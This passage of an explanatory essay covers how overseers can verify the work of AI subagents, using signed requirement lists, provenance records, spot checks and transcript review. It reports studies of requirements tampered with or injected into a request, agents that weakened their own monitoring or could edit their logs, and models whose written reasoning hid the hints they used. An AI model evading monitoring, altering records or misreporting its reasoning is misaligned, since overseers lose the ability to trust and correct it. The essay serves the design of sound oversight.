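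Even this access is partly second-hand. According to the tool's description, the command that opens a web page returns a summary of the page. So an orchestrator that follows a citation may be comparing one summary with another, and would miss any qualification that both leave out.

The evidence that citations improve answers is indirect. On 200 hard search questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% alone, 50.0% when it could call subagents, and 57.7% with the full set of instructions. Besides requiring citations, those instructions encouraged delegation and required much fuller briefs, so we can't attribute the last 7.7 points to citations. Lan and colleagues had to remove training examples that cited invented sources, so requiring citations doesn't guarantee that the sources are real.

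For some training examples, they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker subagents, expecting that unreliable reports would make it check more carefully. They then trained their model on the orchestrator's successful runs. They did not test this pairing separately, but it is a plausible way to teach an overseer to verify what subagents report.

A larger weakness of citations is that they don't reveal what a subagent leaves out. A report on the software contract could give a correct page number for every statement and still omit the price clause on page 40. To catch that, the orchestrator would need a record of which pages the subagent opened. If the record showed only the first 30, the orchestrator would know it couldn't conclude from the report that the later pages contained nothing important.

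### Signing the requirements

Information can also be lost on its way down the hierarchy, and an agent can't meet a requirement it never receives. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to protect that information in *Signed but Not Safe*. In each of their 48 main tasks, an orchestrator reads a business request, such as one for access to a computer system. The request mixes two mandatory requirements with preferences, background and a withdrawn draft. Two subagents each propose part of the settings, and a final agent combines their proposals into a decision. Only the orchestrator sees the original request.

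The simplest handoff was a free-text summary. A structured version put the requirements in labelled fields, and another added a model that checked the final decision against them. In the other two versions, the orchestrator had to quote each requirement word for word from the request and translate it into a rule that a program could test. The program dropped any quotation that wasn't in the request, and later tested the decision against every rule. If the decision failed, the program allowed one attempt to fix it, and refused to act if it still failed. In one of these versions, the program also cryptographically signed the list of requirements so that any later change could be detected.

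The table shows how often the small model Qwen3 8B carried out a decision that broke a requirement. In the second column, another model shortened the handoff to 120 words. In the third, a go-between rewrote a requirement, for example by turning it into advice. In the fourth, an attacker added a line to the request before the orchestrator read it.

| Handoff | No interference | Shortened | Altered on the way | Request altered first |
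|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 63% | 75% | 92% | 83% |
| Structured fields | 56% | 56% | 92% | 79% |
| Structured fields and a model checker | 19% | 17% | 52% | Not tested |
| Unsigned list and a program | 15% | 15% | 79% | 42% |
| Signed list and a program | 15% | 15% | 0% | 38% |

Structured fields alone helped little. Checking the decision helped much more, but mostly because the system refused to act. With a signed list and no interference, it refused in 40% of runs. It decided correctly in 44%, no more often than with structured fields and no check.

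The signature made a difference when a go-between altered the list. Without it, the program enforced the forged requirement. Signing the list let the system detect every alteration and stop, so it never broke a requirement, but it never finished a task either. A company would probably accept that when the task is a large payment, but it also means that anyone who can alter messages can halt the work.

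A signature proves only that the list hasn't changed since the program signed it. When the attacker had already altered the request, the orchestrator copied the false requirement into the list, and the program found the quotation in the request and signed the list. In all the models that Chen and colleagues tested, every violation under this attack came from a list that was wrong before signing. The violation rate reached 64% with gpt-oss-20b and 97% with Gemma 4 12B.

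Those two models also had less to gain from the signed lists when nobody interfered. They broke requirements in only 3% and 8% of runs with structured fields, but in 11% and 17% with signed lists, because the program enforced some requirements that the orchestrator had copied or translated wrongly. When the researchers gave Qwen a perfect list, violations fell to zero. The weak point is therefore the step where a model decides what the request requires, and a person may have to confirm the list at that step.

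Chen and colleagues tried further automatic checks before signing, such as looking for words like "must" that no item on the list covered. These checks blocked every decision that the attack would have corrupted, but they also refused 11% to 46% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. This is a best-case result because the researchers knew the attack's wording when they wrote some of the checks.

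### Records that travel with a claim

A developer could apply the same approach to the findings that subagents report to their overseers. Each claim would carry a provenance record with the exact quotation, the document and page, the document's author, and whether another agent had checked the claim. Hu recommended something similar after finding that an instruction to trust only verified claims worked for only two of six models. If the record stores the result of the check in a status field, a program can read it the same way every time.

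The agent that makes a claim shouldn't also record whether the claim has been verified. If a subagent can mark its own work "verified", the overseer has to take that label on trust too. Chen and colleagues' draft rules would require a fingerprint of the original request, the identity and version of the model that extracted each requirement, and the results of the checks. A program can record all of these.

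Programs may also judge compliance better than models when the rule is exact. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program caught 79% and a model given the same information caught 59%. The program could not have caught all of them because the orchestrator's list was wrong.

An overseer can also compare a report with the resources used to produce it and with what happened in the world. The low price of audits in Gujarat was a clue that auditors were skipping measurements. Similarly, a subagent that has read only 3,000 tokens of a long contract can't have reviewed the whole thing, even if it claims it did. In the simulated trading firm, an overseer would have learned more from the accounts than from the manager's mild messages. These checks take little effort, but they catch skipped work more easily than work done badly.

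### Spot checks

Reading every transcript would cancel most of the benefit of delegation, so an overseer might read a few at random. Suppose that ten of 200 reports are false and that she checks ten of the 200 against their transcripts. The probability that all ten she checks are sound is (190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191), or about 0.59, so she has a 41% chance of finding at least one false report. On average, 9.5 of the ten false reports go undetected.

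If she checks 20%, as the colleges did in Gujarat, her chance of finding at least one false report rises to 90%, but she still misses eight on average. These figures assume that she recognises every false report she checks. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one with a 5% sample falls from 41% to about 23%.

Spot checks are therefore a poor way to stop a particular error. They are better for estimating how often errors happen, and for changing the behaviour of subordinates who expect them. The effect on behaviour may not carry over to AI agents. An auditor in Gujarat knew about the rechecks and later lost money for inaccuracy, but a subagent has no pay to lose. Its developer has to act on the result by changing its instructions or training.

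However, an overseer who finds a fault in one AI agent's report can learn much more about the other agents than an inspector who catches one dishonest auditor learns about the other auditors. If all 200 subagents run on the same model, a fault in one report may well be present in others. The overseer can describe the fault and have a program or another agent search all 200 transcripts for it.

Ten transcripts of 120,000 tokens each come to roughly 900,000 words of ordinary English, which would take a person about 60 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An orchestrator can read faster, but the transcripts would clutter its context, as Garg found. Having a separate agent review them would keep the orchestrator's context clean, but the orchestrator would then receive another summary.

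It usually makes more sense for the overseer to check the evidence only for the claims on which a decision depends. She should still check some reports at random, because otherwise she will check only the ones she already doubts. She should also sometimes start from the source instead of the report. For instance, the user of a personal agent could read one day's mail in full each month to see what the agent left out.

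### Evidence that nobody can use

All of these remedies depend on the overseer having the time, background and skill to use the evidence. Reagan could have read the memorandum that accompanied his authorisation of the arms sales, but he didn't. People who reviewed long lists of an agent's steps felt overwhelmed and missed errors. An overseer without legal training could read the clause on page 40 of the contract and fail to see that it allows the price to double.

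The two large studies support this point, because in each case somebody built the capacity to examine the evidence as well as the access to it. Gujarat's regulator had received audit reports for years but thought them so unreliable that it hardly used them. In the experiment, engineers with the right equipment did the rechecking. China's central government used software to compare stations, because no official could have watched more than 1,600 of them every hour.

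More approvals don't create that capacity. After Garg found that his subagents were missing the guidance he had switched on, he considered making the orchestrator ask his permission before launching any of them. He decided against it for most cases because he expected he would soon approve the requests without thinking about them. Instead, he had the orchestrator tell each subagent which guidance file to load, which fixed the fault without him having to judge anything.

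### Delegating less

An orchestrator that reads the contract itself doesn't have to judge a subagent's report on it. Anthropic advises separating contexts mainly when someone can say in advance what to extract, which implies that the main agent should keep more of the open-ended work.

After two of his subagents each had to learn the same part of a program, Garg concluded that tasks which need the same understanding should usually stay together. One of his rules is that an orchestrator planning to use five or more subagents should first consider merging some of their tasks. He based the number on a few sessions with one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and doesn't present it as a general limit.

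Merging also removes handoffs, and so removes some of the places where a caveat can disappear. But it takes longer. Three of Garg's subagents working in parallel finished in about 12 minutes, while the same tasks would have taken about 25 minutes in sequence. Merging also puts more text into one context and removes a possible second reader.

Keeping all the work in one agent can greatly reduce accuracy on hard searches. The model that Lan and colleagues trained scored 73.3% on a Chinese-language test of difficult web research when it could delegate, and 53.3% when it had to work alone in a single context. A better single-agent design would probably narrow the gap, because the model had been trained to delegate and, when working alone, had no other way to manage a full context. But delegation lowered accuracy on Stojanovska and colleagues' short questions about recent facts. Together, the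 two results favour delegating only when the reading won't fit comfortably in one context.

A principal can also delegate the search but read the key documents directly. For example, a subagent could go through 60 contracts and return the three with unusual price terms, and the orchestrator could then read those three in full. The orchestrator would still miss any contract the subagent wrongly passed over, but it wouldn't have to rely on a summary of the most important clauses.

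### What is easier and harder to inspect in an AI agent

A developer can keep a complete record of what an AI agent read, wrote and did, and no president has ever had such a record of his staff. Reading it afterwards doesn't change what the agent did, whereas factories in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their cleaning equipment just for the audits. The developer can also rerun the task with one thing changed. If the agent's first report left out the price clause, but a rerun includes it when the brief mentions costs, the brief probably caused the omission.

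Replaying a task once proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Web pages may also have changed since the original task. Complete records of a personal agent would contain its user's letters and those of everyone who wrote to the user, which is a good reason not to keep all the records indefinitely.

The agent also must not be able to alter the records. Developers can't take this for granted, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring. An agent that can edit its log can change the evidence its overseers rely on, as the Chinese officials could before automation.

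People are easier to inspect than AI agents in some ways. A government department writes far less than a team of agents running around the clock, and its members remember things that nobody wrote down. A worried official may also go to an inspector general unprompted, but a subagent that has been discarded can't come forward if its finding turns out to matter a month later.

An overseer can read an agent's written reasoning, unlike a human adviser's private thoughts, but that reasoning may not describe what caused the agent to act. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may be more open, but an overseer still can't assume that an innocent explanation in a transcript is the real one. She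 can test the explanation instead. If a subagent wrote that it left out the price clause to save space, she can give it more room and see whether it includes the clause.
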